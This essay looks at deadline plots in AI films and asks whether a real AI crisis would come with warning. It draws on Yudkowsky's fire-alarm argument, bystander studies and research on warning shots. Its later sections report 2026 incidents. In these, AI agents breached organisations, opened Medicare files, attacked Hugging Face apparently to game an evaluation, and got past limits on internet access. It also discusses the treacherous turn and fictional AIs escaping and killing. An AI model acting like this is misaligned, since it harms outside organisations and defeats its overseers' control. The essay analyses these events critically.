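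The Soviet government also had time to act, and its deadline was public. Until 11 p.m. on the second day, it could have decided not to switch Guardian on. This would not have disabled Colossus, but it would have kept Soviet missiles under human control and left Colossus without a second machine to merge with. There was already reason for caution. Colossus had found Guardian when the CIA had not, and Colossus's designer could only suggest that it might be built better than he had thought. But the Americans spent the time embarrassed that they had lost their lead, and nobody in Moscow seems to have considered postponing the activation.

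The novel gives more warning than the film does before Colossus is switched on. Dellinger (2019), in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*, summarises an opening in which Forbin has misgivings about the machine but the President is eager to activate it anyway. A colleague with similar worries suggests that *Frankenstein* should be banned reading for scientists, and Forbin replies that it should be required reading for nonscientists. In the film, a similar line comes only after Colossus has taken over. The novel's first pages, which BingeBooks reprints, even contain a countdown, though Forbin is counting down to what he expects to be a success. He is sitting in an armoured car five minutes before what he thinks of as the great moment, after twelve years of work.

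I find the novel's version more troubling than the film's. In the film, people miss their chance to act because the designer believes in his machine. In the novel, the designer tells the President about his doubts while there is still time, but the President wants to be rid of the responsibility and goes ahead, so the early warning does not save the people in the book.

### How much of the countdown plot survives

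*Colossus* can be read as an attack on the idea that people will have time to act. It has as many deadlines as an ordinary thriller, but the machine sets them to get what it wants. Colossus has allowed the humans the time they think they have gained. In the last scene it tells Forbin that he will one day love it. He answers "Never!", and the film ends with the machine in charge.

The novel is harsher than the film about what meeting a deadline achieves. Both sides reconnect the computers in time, and the computers destroy both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands. When Colossus discovers the sabotage of the warheads, it also fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. Jones wrote a rescue into the 1974 sequel, *The Fall of Colossus*, but it comes five years late. According to Dellinger, Martians contact the resistance by radio and explain how to strip the computer of its memory. Forbin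 then learns that Colossus had foreseen a threat from Mars and was preparing to meet it, but the Martians are already on their way to a defenceless Earth.

The other reading is that the film drops the rescue but keeps much of the rest of the countdown plot. Colossus tells its opponents what it wants and what will happen if they refuse, and later it explains its whole programme on television. From the first ultimatum onward, the people in the control rooms know who is acting against them and why, although they learn this too late for it to help. The audience can follow the crisis too, as a thriller requires.

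Colossus has a reason within the story to talk so much. It rules by threats, which only work on people who have heard them. It also has to state its demands because it needs people to aim its missiles, install its cameras, build its voice and clear half a million inhabitants off Crete to make room for its successor. It keeps quiet about the sabotage because silence serves it better there.

Colossus's builders give it the missiles on the first day, so it also doesn't have to spend years behaving well until it is strong enough to turn on people, the pattern the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. A system with less power at the start would have more reason to hide its aims. A system that could get its work done without frightening anyone, by paying people or misleading them about what the work was for, would not need ultimatums, and the officials in the control room would have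 no message on the screen to argue about.

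## AI thrillers from 2023 to 2026

The Entity, the cyber weapon in the two most recent *Mission: Impossible* films, starts out by hiding, which Colossus never needed to do. Officials sent it aboard a new Russian submarine, the *Sevastopol*, to test what it could sabotage. It tricked the crew into sinking themselves with their own torpedo and then escaped onto the world's networks. As in the two older films, the trouble is easiest to prevent before the hero has heard of it and before any countdown has started.

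### Three days to stop the Entity

In *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), most of the governments that know about an AI called the Entity want to own it. They compete for a two-part key to a chamber in a sunken submarine. The chamber holds the Entity's original source code, and whoever has the code can control or destroy the Entity.

In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), an arms dealer sets the deadline, not the AI, which is called the Entity. Ethan Hunt has to get the complete key before she sells it the next day aboard the Orient Express. Nobody knows what terrible thing the Entity might do, or when. Hunt has the key by the end of the film, but the Entity is still at large because its code is at the bottom of the Bering Sea.

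In *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity has been taking over the world's nuclear weapons, and in three days it will control the rest and launch them all. President Sloane, her advisers and Hunt all know this, and Hunt persuades Sloane to let him dive for the source code.

Officials can estimate how many days remain because the Entity takes over the arsenals piece by piece. Similarly, Healy could make her estimate in *WarGames* because the launch code filled in one character at a time. If the Entity had quietly infiltrated every arsenal and then seized them all at once, the President would have had no estimate to discuss.

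The Entity also reveals its plan to Hunt when he makes contact with it, showing him visions of nuclear war and demanding access to a digital bunker in South Africa where it can survive. Like Colossus, it has to talk because it needs a person's help. Hunt's team uses this need to build a trap. His colleague Luther Stickell has written malware called the Poison Pill, which Hunt must plug into the module that holds the source code. The Entity will then flee into what it mistakes for the bunker's mainframe, a small drive that Hunt's ally Grace can pull out. The trap works only because the Entity is about to destroy the networks it runs on and needs Hunt's help to reach the bunker.

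People cause most of the shorter countdowns. Hunt's enemy Gabriel, who used to work for the Entity, leaves Luther trapped with a time bomb and later brings a timed nuclear device to the bunker. President Sloane could launch a nuclear strike before the Entity does, but she refuses, as Beringer eventually does in *WarGames*. In the end, Hunt plugs in the Poison Pill while hanging from a parachute, and Grace captures the Entity just before the missiles launch.

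The Entity's source code descends from the Rabbit's Foot, the object that Hunt had 48 hours to find in *Mission: Impossible III*. By meeting that deadline in 2006, he helped create the one he faces in 2025. The earlier film used most of the same plot devices without an AI. The filmmakers came up with the Entity only after a change of cast, when they had already committed to making the new films.

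### A timer the AI does not control

*Mercy* (2026) has a 90-minute countdown because AIs in the film's Los Angeles may not kill people. The court instead straps each defendant into a chair that kills him when its own timer runs out. The AI judge, Maddox, does not control the timer. She can only open the chair, which she will do if the defendant, Chris Raven, lowers his calculated probability of guilt from 97.5 percent to 92 percent. If the court's percentages are accurate, the chair kills a defendant whose probability stays just above 92 percent even though he has about a one in twelve chance of being innocent.

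Raven, whom Bahr describes as one of the original champions of the AI judges, clears himself with time to spare. He chooses to stay in the chair because, as long as the trial continues, he can use Maddox's access to everyone's records to hunt for the real killer. The killer, Rob Nelson, drives a truck full of explosives into the courthouse, and the crash forces the court's network to restart. The timer keeps running despite the acquittal, and Maddox comes back online just in time to let Raven out. The AI is on his side by then, but a simple timer and a network fault nearly kill him.

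Moria's *Mercy (2026)*, a review on a website about fantastic cinema, complains that the trial takes place less than 24 hours after the murder, before the police could have processed the forensic evidence, and that no human reviews the judge's decision. The film addresses neither point. Moria interprets its ending as relief that the process works.

But the process had already failed in the court's first case, when it executed Rob's innocent brother, David Webb. Raven's police partner, Jaq Diallo, had taken the phone that would have cleared David and thrown it in a river, because she wanted the first AI verdict to be a success. David presumably had his 90 minutes too. Nothing flagged the mistake when he died, the court went on trying people, and the truth comes out only because Rob takes revenge. This is the more serious failure of an AI system in the film, and the film spends only a few minutes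 on it at the end.

### A date from the future

In *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, which reached American cinemas in February 2026, a ragged man walks into a Los Angeles diner and tells the customers that he comes from a future ruined by AI. Coyle notes in *Sam Rockwell Amusingly Battles an AI Apocalypse* that the man wears a countdown on his watch. It shows the time left until a nine-year-old boy who lives nearby finishes building the AI that will cause the disaster.

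The traveller wants to install safety protocols before the boy's system becomes conscious. He does not hope to prevent AI altogether, since he believes somebody will build it in any version of history. Some combination of the people in the diner can install the protocols, but he does not know which, so he keeps going back and recruiting different groups. He is on his 117th attempt.

After several deaths and an attack by a giant centaur made of kittens, one recruit, Ingrid, gets the protocol installed as the countdown nears zero. The survivors celebrate, but the traveller senses that something is wrong and leaves for the future, and Ingrid realises that the AI has tricked them. The traveller returns to the diner with a new plan to infect the whole world with Ingrid's allergy to electronics, and begins his speech for the 118th time.

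The heroes of this film meet the deadline and still lose. They don't realize it at first, because a protocol that the AI has bypassed looks the same to them as one that works. Forbin's team had the same problem with the half hour of silence in *Colossus*. The newer film is a comedy, but it takes the point further than most serious thrillers do.

The film also makes it unusually clear where a known date would have to come from, because the only person who knows when the dangerous AI will arrive has already lived through it. He can fail and go back. If each attempt had the same 2.5 percent chance of success, 117 failures in a row would happen only about one time in twenty, so his real chance per attempt is probably lower. Coyle ends his review on the thought that one attempt will eventually succeed, but only the time traveler can repeat the same evening.

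The British Film Institute's reviewer finds *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* more hopeful than its pessimistic twists suggest. The reviewer thinks the film presents the dominance of generative AI as far from inevitable, and admires its anger at people's passivity. On this reading, the traveller's willingness to start again matters more than his record.

### Time limits on the machine, and no date at all

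*Tron: Ares* (2025) puts an exact time limit on the AI instead of on the people it threatens. Companies in the film can use lasers to bring computer programs into the physical world as soldiers and vehicles, but these fall apart after 29 minutes. When Ares, a combat program owned by Julian Dillinger, chases Eve Kim, the head of a rival company, he corners her just as his time is running out. Anyone he is hunting has to survive for 29 minutes, and then he is gone until Dillinger sends him out again.

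In *Tron: Ares* (2025), programs brought into the real world last only 29 minutes, so everyone wants the "permanence code", which removes the limit. Dillinger orders his programs to get it by any means. When his mother tries to turn off the lasers, the program Athena treats her as an obstacle to that order and stabs her. Colleagues of his rival, Eve Kim, shut down his system by hacking into it from elsewhere, where Athena can't stop them. Ares, who has turned against Dillinger, receives the code and becomes permanent. The film presents this as a happy ending, although the time limit was the most reliable safeguard anyone had.

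The threatened AI takeover in *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) has no fixed date. The military android AMELIA appears to have escaped from the army and begins killing people. But Christian, a cybersecurity expert who campaigns against AI, is controlling her and has faked the warning that everyone is responding to. He wants to frighten G20 leaders into eliminating AI from the global economy.

AMELIA becomes a real danger only later, in a vault, when the heroes turn her against Christian. She restarts with a mind of her own and sets out to merge with a much more powerful AI and exterminate humanity. Only the handful of people in the building know, and they have no idea how long the merger will take. They stop her with an electromagnetic pulse device hidden in the arm of another android, M3GAN, but the pulse destroys M3GAN too. M3GAN survives through a backup for the second time and reappears on a home computer.

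### Where the deadlines come from

The table puts the same questions to all six films.

| Film | What sets the deadline | Who can see it | How long it is | What can stop the machine | When people stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dead Reckoning Part One* | The sale of a key | Hunt's team and its rivals | About a day | Source code in a sunken submarine | Not in this film |
| *The Final Reckoning* | The Entity's takeover of the last nuclear arsenals | The President, her advisers and Hunt's team | Three days | Malware and a drive to trap it | Just before launch |
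| *Mercy* | A court rule | Raven, the judge and the audience | 90 minutes | Evidence that lets the judge open the chair | Just before the timer ends |
| *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* | The creation of the AI | The traveller and those he tells | A few hours | Safety protocols | They only think they have |
| *Tron: Ares* | The programs' limited life in the physical world | The programs and the companies | 29 minutes at a time | The limit itself, or a shutdown of Dillinger's system | When Eve's colleagues shut it down |
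| *M3GAN 2.0* | Nothing fixed | Nobody | Unknown | An electromagnetic pulse | During the merger |

Of the six films, only *M3GAN 2.0* has no deadline. In the other five, two deadlines come from the AI itself, one from nuclear weapons, one from a court, and one, in *Dead Reckoning*, from a private sale.

*The Final Reckoning* could also go in the AI group, because the Entity's speed sets the three-day limit, whereas a missile's flight time sets the half hour in *WarGames*. It belongs with the nuclear films because the warheads make the third day a clear endpoint. If the Entity spent those three days taking over banks or power stations instead, officials would have to argue about which moment counted as the end.

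Of the two deadlines that come from the AI, the one in *Tron: Ares* limits the machine, so the heroes benefit from every minute that passes. *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* is the only one of the six films in which people race against the arrival of a dangerous AI, as they do in the real argument about AI risk, and they know the date only because of time travel.

These six films cannot show how common countdowns are, because they were chosen for a study of countdowns. At least forty notable films from 2023 to 2026 have an AI as a main character or an important part of the plot, and it is easy to find ones without a countdown. In *Subservience* (2024), a man buys a household android that becomes hostile but sets the family no deadline. *Afraid* (2024), which Moria considers the only film of its time that might show the influence of real AI, is about a home assistant that gains more and more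 influence over a family. Other films have a public date but no bomb, such as the Spanish thriller *Artificial Justice* (2024), which is about a referendum on whether software should take over much of the work of judges.

Nobody seems to have published a content analysis that counts deadlines in AI films, though one would be feasible. For *Who Makes AI?* (2023), Cave, Dihal and colleagues went through 142 influential films from a century of cinema to find out how many of the AI scientists in them were women. A count of deadlines would also need to include thrillers without AI, because Bordwell's impression is that deadlines turn up in every genre. If he is right, then even if 70 percent of AI films had them, that might only reflect how Hollywood films in general are plotted.

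### Why quiet defeats seldom reach the screen

Even a perfect count would only measure what studios make, and studios do not choose stories for their likelihood. Nick Bostrom made this argument in a 2002 paper on existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. He asked readers when they had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning or being replaced. He thought this might be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but not much fun to watch.

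Nick Bostrom argued that if people get their sense of what is realistic partly from films and novels, they will overestimate the probability of disasters that make good stories, because those feel familiar. He called this error good-story bias and suggested correcting for it by giving more credence to dull scenarios and less to dramatic ones.

Humanity could lose to AI without anyone noticing until the defeat was complete, but a screenwriter can do very little with that possibility. The characters would have no reason to act, no obstacle to overcome and no moment at which they might still succeed, so the film would only show their ordinary lives.

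An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose there are 1,000 possible AI disasters, of which 100 come with a warning and a deadline. Studios film one in ten of these, which makes 10 films, and one in 300 of the other 900, which makes 3. A viewer who sees all 13 finds a countdown in 77 percent of them, although only 10 percent of the possible disasters have one. If 500 of the disasters had a countdown and studios filmed them at the same rates, the share of countdown films would rise to about 97 percent. Countdowns would be five times as common among the possible disasters, but the films would look nearly the same to a viewer.

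The argument does not show that a real crisis would be hard to recognize, and dramatic things do happen, as they did to Petrov in his bunker. Bostrom also assumed that fiction shapes people's expectations without measuring how much. Some of the worrying scenarios in AI safety are themselves good stories. The treacherous turn, in which an AI pretends to be loyal until it is strong enough to strike, follows an old plot about a disloyal servant, so anyone who corrects for good-story bias should probably be a little more suspicious of it as well.

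A defender of countdown films could also say that they show only the last hours of a long process, and that nobody who watches a film about the last night of a siege concludes that sieges take one night. This fits the Entity's story. Its makers released it long before Hunt heard of it, two months pass between the two films, and the three-day countdown covers only the end. But *The Final Reckoning* also puts the best chance of stopping the Entity in those last hours, when it has the most power. *Colossus* shows the last hours too, but by then the humans have no chance left.

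Other films have no public countdown. In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system. The systems become far more capable than their users and eventually say goodbye and leave together. Nobody tries to stop them, and they cause no harm beyond heartbreak. The film shows that an audience will watch machines outgrow people without a countdown, as long as there is a love story to follow.

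*Ex Machina* (2015) is closer to the danger Bostrom had in mind. Caleb, a young programmer, spends a week at the remote house of his employer, Nathan, testing an android named Ava. The outside world never learns of any danger. Caleb has a private deadline, because Nathan intends to replace Ava with a newer model and Caleb wants to get her out first. He tells her he will get Nathan drunk that night, reprogram the locks, and leave with her when she cuts the power at ten o'clock.

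Nathan has been listening through a hidden camera. He knows the plan and the hour, so he stays sober and tells Caleb the plan has failed. Caleb answers that he suspected Nathan was listening and had changed the locks the day before. At ten the power goes out and the doors open. Ava kills Nathan, leaves Caleb locked in the house and flies away in the helicopter sent to collect Caleb.

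## Whether an AI crisis would announce itself

In *Ex Machina*, Ava leaves the house before anyone outside it could hear of a danger. In other films, the characters have a wall of screens to watch, or a President has three days to act. AI researchers have argued for years over whether real people would get that kind of warning, and in the summer of 2026 some real incidents became part of the argument.

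### Yudkowsky's argument that there will be no alarm

In an essay published in October 2017, Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm gets people to leave a building by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears the bell and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody who walks out has to worry about looking silly. He thought alarms were poor evidence of fire, as he could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a fire. Smoke from under a door is better evidence, yet people who will sit and look at smoke will get up when a bell rings.

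Some people in 2017 thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work, was too far away for useful safety research. They thought the work could start when AGI came closer. Yudkowsky objected that this plan needed a signal and nobody had named one. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If telescopes showed an alien ship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. Anyone who proposed waiting would need a schedule for what to start when, and those who wanted to wait for AGI had none.

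Experts could not provide the signal either, he argued, because even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Leo Szilard, who was there for the 1939 conversation, remembered it a little differently. He recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. In Szilard's account, Fermi's forecast was defensible, but he was wrong to relax because of it.

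Yudkowsky argues that people misjudge how close an invention is because it arrives when the best-informed people in the world know enough, while everyone else judges by how hard the problem looks to them. The problem keeps looking hard because researchers spend their days on whatever their current tools can barely do.

Yudkowsky's examples are all forecasts that placed an event too far in the future, but others have missed in the opposite direction. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Misses in both directions still support Yudkowsky's main point that forecasts carry little information about timing. They don't support a suspicion that "fifty years" means "soon", and he conceded this.

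He also described a conference at which famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, they gave two tentative answers. One was that programs would not reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. Programs passed 90 percent in 2019, so the forecast seems to have held for its two years, but not much longer.

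A survey of 352 machine-learning researchers asked one group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and another group when they would be able to do every task better and more cheaply. The middle estimates were 121 years and 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that the respondents had no real model of the future. A less damning explanation is that the first group had just given later and later dates for a list of occupations, and felt obliged to put "all of them" later still. Either way, people could not rely on these estimates to know when to act.

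Yudkowsky accepts in the essay that there will be evidence, but he claims that people will always be able to argue about it. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers learned both that AI had progressed and that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Each new success can be read in both ways, so he predicted that no sign short of a working AGI would persuade everyone. He added that any general panic would come by coincidence, perhaps because of a Hollywood movie.

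His argument concerns the arrival of a technology, which is a different event from a catastrophe. The Wright brothers surprised almost everybody, but engineers still had decades of crashes to learn from before anybody built an airliner for hundreds of passengers. So AGI could arrive without notice, and small accidents could still reveal its dangers early. It could also arrive on a date that everyone had predicted and give no sign that it was unsafe. Colossus comes into service with a presidential broadcast, and nobody at the White House party is worried. The essay supports the claim that people won't agree beforehand on when dangerous AI is near. It has much less bearing on whether they would recognise a dangerous system once they had one.

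### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's account of why people ignore smoke relied on an experiment in Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). The experimenters invited male students at Columbia University to talk about life at a city university and had them fill in a questionnaire first. While the students wrote, smoke began to come through a vent in the wall. The experimenters watched whether anyone would leave to report it, and ended the session after six minutes if nobody had.

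In an experiment in which a room filled with smoke, 18 of the 24 students who sat alone (75 percent) reported it. Gizmodo's *Watch people try to act cool in a room filling with smoke* puts their typical delay at about two minutes. Ten other students each sat with two accomplices of the experimenters, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of the ten reported it, while the rest coughed, rubbed their eyes and kept working. In the last version, all three people were ordinary participants, and someone reported the smoke in three of eight groups (38 percent).

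The 38 percent reporting rate for groups of three is worse than it looks, because any one member could have reported the smoke. Students who were alone stayed silent 25 percent of the time. If group members had behaved the same way, all three would have stayed silent only about 1.6 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), and about 98 percent of the groups would have reported the smoke.

In interviews afterwards, almost all the students who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a truth gas. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the others. Yudkowsky thought they stayed because they feared embarrassment, though that was not the reason they gave. Latané and Darley thought each student saw calm faces and concluded there was no danger. A fire alarm gives a student who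 is hiding his fear permission to leave, but it may not change the mind of one who sincerely believes the smoke is steam and needs better information.

FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives a further explanation from Latané and Darley's related work. They called it diffusion of responsibility, meaning that people in a group each do less because they assume somebody else will step in. The idea applies easily to governments, which can each expect another government, or the companies, to deal with a dangerous system.

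The samples were small, and later results have been mixed. *The bystander-effect* (Peter Fischer and colleagues, 2011) pooled decades of experiments with more than 7,000 participants and found that other people's presence reduces helping, but less so when the emergency is clearly dangerous. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* describes a 2019 study in which Marie Rosenkrantz Lindegaard's team examined security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Lancaster, Amsterdam and Cape Town. According to Skeptoid, bystanders intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and more often when more of them were present.

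Everybody can see what a street fight is, but smoke in a waiting room is ambiguous. If bystanders fail to act mainly when an event is ambiguous, groups will probably act on an AI crisis they can recognize, as they do in the films, and will probably not act on the ambiguous kind that Yudkowsky expected.

### Somebody has to build the alarm

Katja Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that Yudkowsky had misunderstood fires. She noticed that in a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stay in their seats even though a fire alarm is ringing. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait to be told what to do, and they respond at once to a person in an official vest. She also considered the 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, in which ten people died, all in the restaurant. Some apparently died because they wanted to finish or pay for their meals, though she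 was unsure how well the evidence supported that explanation.

Grace thinks alarms work, when they do, for several reasons. They wake people who are asleep, the noise is unbearable, and in a school or dormitory someone in authority will be angry with anyone who stays. An alarm also gives nervous people a reason to leave other than their own fear. These effects all come in degrees, so she sees no need for a single moment that frees everybody to act.

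Grace also did not think that people usually wait for an alarm. When there may be a fire, someone remarks on a smell, someone else agrees, a third person goes to look, and concern rises or falls as they compare impressions. Societies do something similar. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the theory that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and national bans followed, but only because a few scientists had already been worried enough to investigate. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on limits for genetic engineering after a few of them had pushed for it, though others opposed them until the end. Grace admitted that this process did not look obviously adequate for AI, but she disagreed that people are totally paralyzed without an alarm.

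I think her best point is that fire alarms are social inventions. Long before any fire, when being cautious wasn't embarrassing, some people decided how much smoke should set off the siren and others made the rule that everyone must leave. If AI has no such alarm, that is partly because nobody has created one.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) proposes a scale of five warning levels, modelled on the indicators that intelligence analysts watch. Level 0 means normal operation, with no indicators of loss of control in research, testing or live use. In the institute's *Q&A* (2026) on the report, its writers, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, Ritika Verma and Steven Kelly, discuss how to track warning shots and report them to policymakers before a point of no return.

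Setting the threshold is the hard part. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that researchers have already found deception, self-preservation and the beginnings of autonomous replication in advanced models, so on a strict reading we have already passed Level 0. An alarm set at that level would sound constantly from the day it was installed, and people would soon ignore it. RAND also finds no consensus about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and no common framework for responding.

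### Whether a warning shot would change policy

A more popular hope is that something will go wrong on a small scale first. Nate Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, argued that Covid had already tested this hope. Soares, who runs the research institute where Yudkowsky works, was advising people worried about AI in early 2021 to work on pandemic policy as practice. One obvious goal was a ban on gain-of-function research, in which laboratories make viruses more infectious or more deadly. Few scientists do this research and little money depends on it, and the pandemic had just cost trillions of dollars and, by his count, killed tens of millions of people. By late 2022 the campaigners had achieved almost nothing. Soares expected AI policy to be harder, because companies want AI much more than anyone wants gain-of-function research.

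People who replied to the post pointed out that Covid is only one case, and that governments had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, destroyed most chemical weapons and phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. One of them recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. This explains several of the successes, but it also suggests that AI, which many people want, would be hard to ban. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception because many governments wanted them, but the two superpowers had the motive and the leverage to stop smaller states from getting them.

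Another reply questioned the purpose of a warning shot. Such an event might convince AI companies that the risk is real, so that they put more effort into safety, whatever legislators do.

In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky reject the countdown plot. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not blunder and leave "a plucky band of heroes" time to shut it down at the last second. If a disaster does come first, they argue, a much weaker system will have caused it, and people may learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used an AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could answer that the real danger is bad people, or that the model was too stupid to see through the terrorist's tricks. Either answer would be a reason to build a smarter model.

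A small AI disaster could provoke a very large response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to. By the same logic, a small AI disaster would be a useful warning if people with a plan were already in office.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, lists eight criteria for an event that would serve as a warning. The event has to be likely, happen while there is still time to act, and be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development as a result, and somebody must have a policy ready. A pandemic that began with AI help would meet several of these criteria but not the one about blame, since scientists still disagree about where Covid came from. It might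 also make people want more AI, to design vaccines. The post also compares two real cyberattacks that did not involve AI. One cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 but made little lasting impression abroad. The other, in 2021, reached only the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but became famous because drivers had to queue for petrol.

Other writers are less gloomy. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that early arguments about AI risk assumed a jump from "seems fine" to "we lose", which looks less likely now that models improve unevenly and companies keep releasing new versions. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post, reports from more than fifteen years of personal experience that concern has grown steadily without any disaster, and very fast since the start of 2026. This is one person's impression, and it is close to Grace's picture.

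The term "warning shot" is also open to interpretation. A comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the essayist Gwern, who was writing in 2023 about the strange and hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person may see a warning where another sees a minor, easily patched bug, because by definition nothing terrible happened that time.

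### What people learn from a near-miss

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley gave participants, some of them from NASA, an account of a manager who let a spacecraft launch without dealing with a possible fault. The mission succeeded in one version and failed in another. In the third, the fault appeared and only luck prevented a disaster. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and much better than the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decision.

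In a second task, participants had to choose whether to drive a rover on Mars through bad weather. Those who learned that earlier rovers had come through such weather unharmed were more willing to drive, because the risk felt lower to them, even though everyone was given the same chance of failure. NASA had in mind the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* and its crew in 2003, which was caused by a piece of foam that broke off the fuel tank. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights without serious harm, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem.

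Near-misses can also frighten people. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) asked participants whether they would protect themselves against a hurricane. Those told that their home had come through earlier storms untouched were less inclined to. Those also told how close the damage had come, for example that a tree had crushed a neighbour's car, were more inclined to. People can therefore see the same escape as evidence of safety or of luck, depending on which details they hear.

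The experiments tested individuals' choices in imaginary situations, often with small stakes, whereas a government responding to an AI incident has investigators and opponents in parliament. Still, the results fit Gwern's complaint rather well, because a company's announcement that it has contained an incident is similar to a report that a house survived a storm.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI systems did real damage to outside organisations, and the dates show how soon anybody knew.

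| What happened | When | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent opened Medicare files in Australia | 18 June | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July |

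The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is the best-documented case. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. It then moved to contain them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also published in August, that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in.

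In *WarGames*, officers at NORAD see an attack that is not happening. By contrast, OpenAI's agents caused real harm, and the victim noticed it before OpenAI knew who was responsible.

The other two intervals are longer, but they measure the time until outsiders found out. Eighty-four days passed between the opening of the Medicare files and the day the Australian government found out, and OpenAI may have known for part of that time. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports breaches in misconfigured evaluations going back to April, so at least three months passed between the earliest breach and the announcement. Outsiders cannot tell how much of each delay was ignorance and how much was silence, though the difference matters little to the people who might have taken precautions.

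The breaches in April and the incident involving Medicare files in June both came before the attack in July, but the public learned of them only after it. As a result, most people heard about the largest incident first. If the public had heard about the earlier ones immediately, they might have served as warnings.

The July attack met the LessWrong post's criteria better than the post predicted most warnings would. It was sudden, and AI's role was not in dispute because OpenAI acknowledged it. It was less visceral than a petrol queue, since few people outside the industry felt any effect. It also provoked a backlash. OpenAI paused some of its training, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the Federal Trade Commission's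 inquiry into the AI companies had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the inquiry was not a response to that disclosure.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the AI industry to slow its pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. This is a stronger response than the collective shrug that Yudkowsky and Soares described in 2025. It also counts against part of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, in which he expected the heads of AI laboratories to go on dismissing fears about AI until very near the end.

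Agreement did not spread much further. In the same month, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. This result would not surprise Soares, although three months is a short time to judge a legislature.

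The July attack was also open to more than one reading, as Gwern would have predicted. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. A worried reader could see this as hundreds of systems breaking into a company to get what they were after, and a calmer one as software gaming a test. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a stronger warning, in which a model is caught doing things that make sense only if it is misaligned and trying to escape. METR's finding doesn't meet that standard. The post also raises the concern that a model capable of this may already be able to cause a catastrophe in some other way.

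People recognised each of these events only after the act, and many were alarmed. Late recognition is still useful if people can prevent further harm. In 2026 they could prevent a great deal, since the agents apparently had no plan beyond their tests. The table also leaves out any incident that nobody has found, and a system that was trying to stay hidden would be the most likely to be missing.

Detection may be getting faster. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and had published an account by 25 September, so this time it detected the breach within five days, though the agent had again got out before anyone stopped it.

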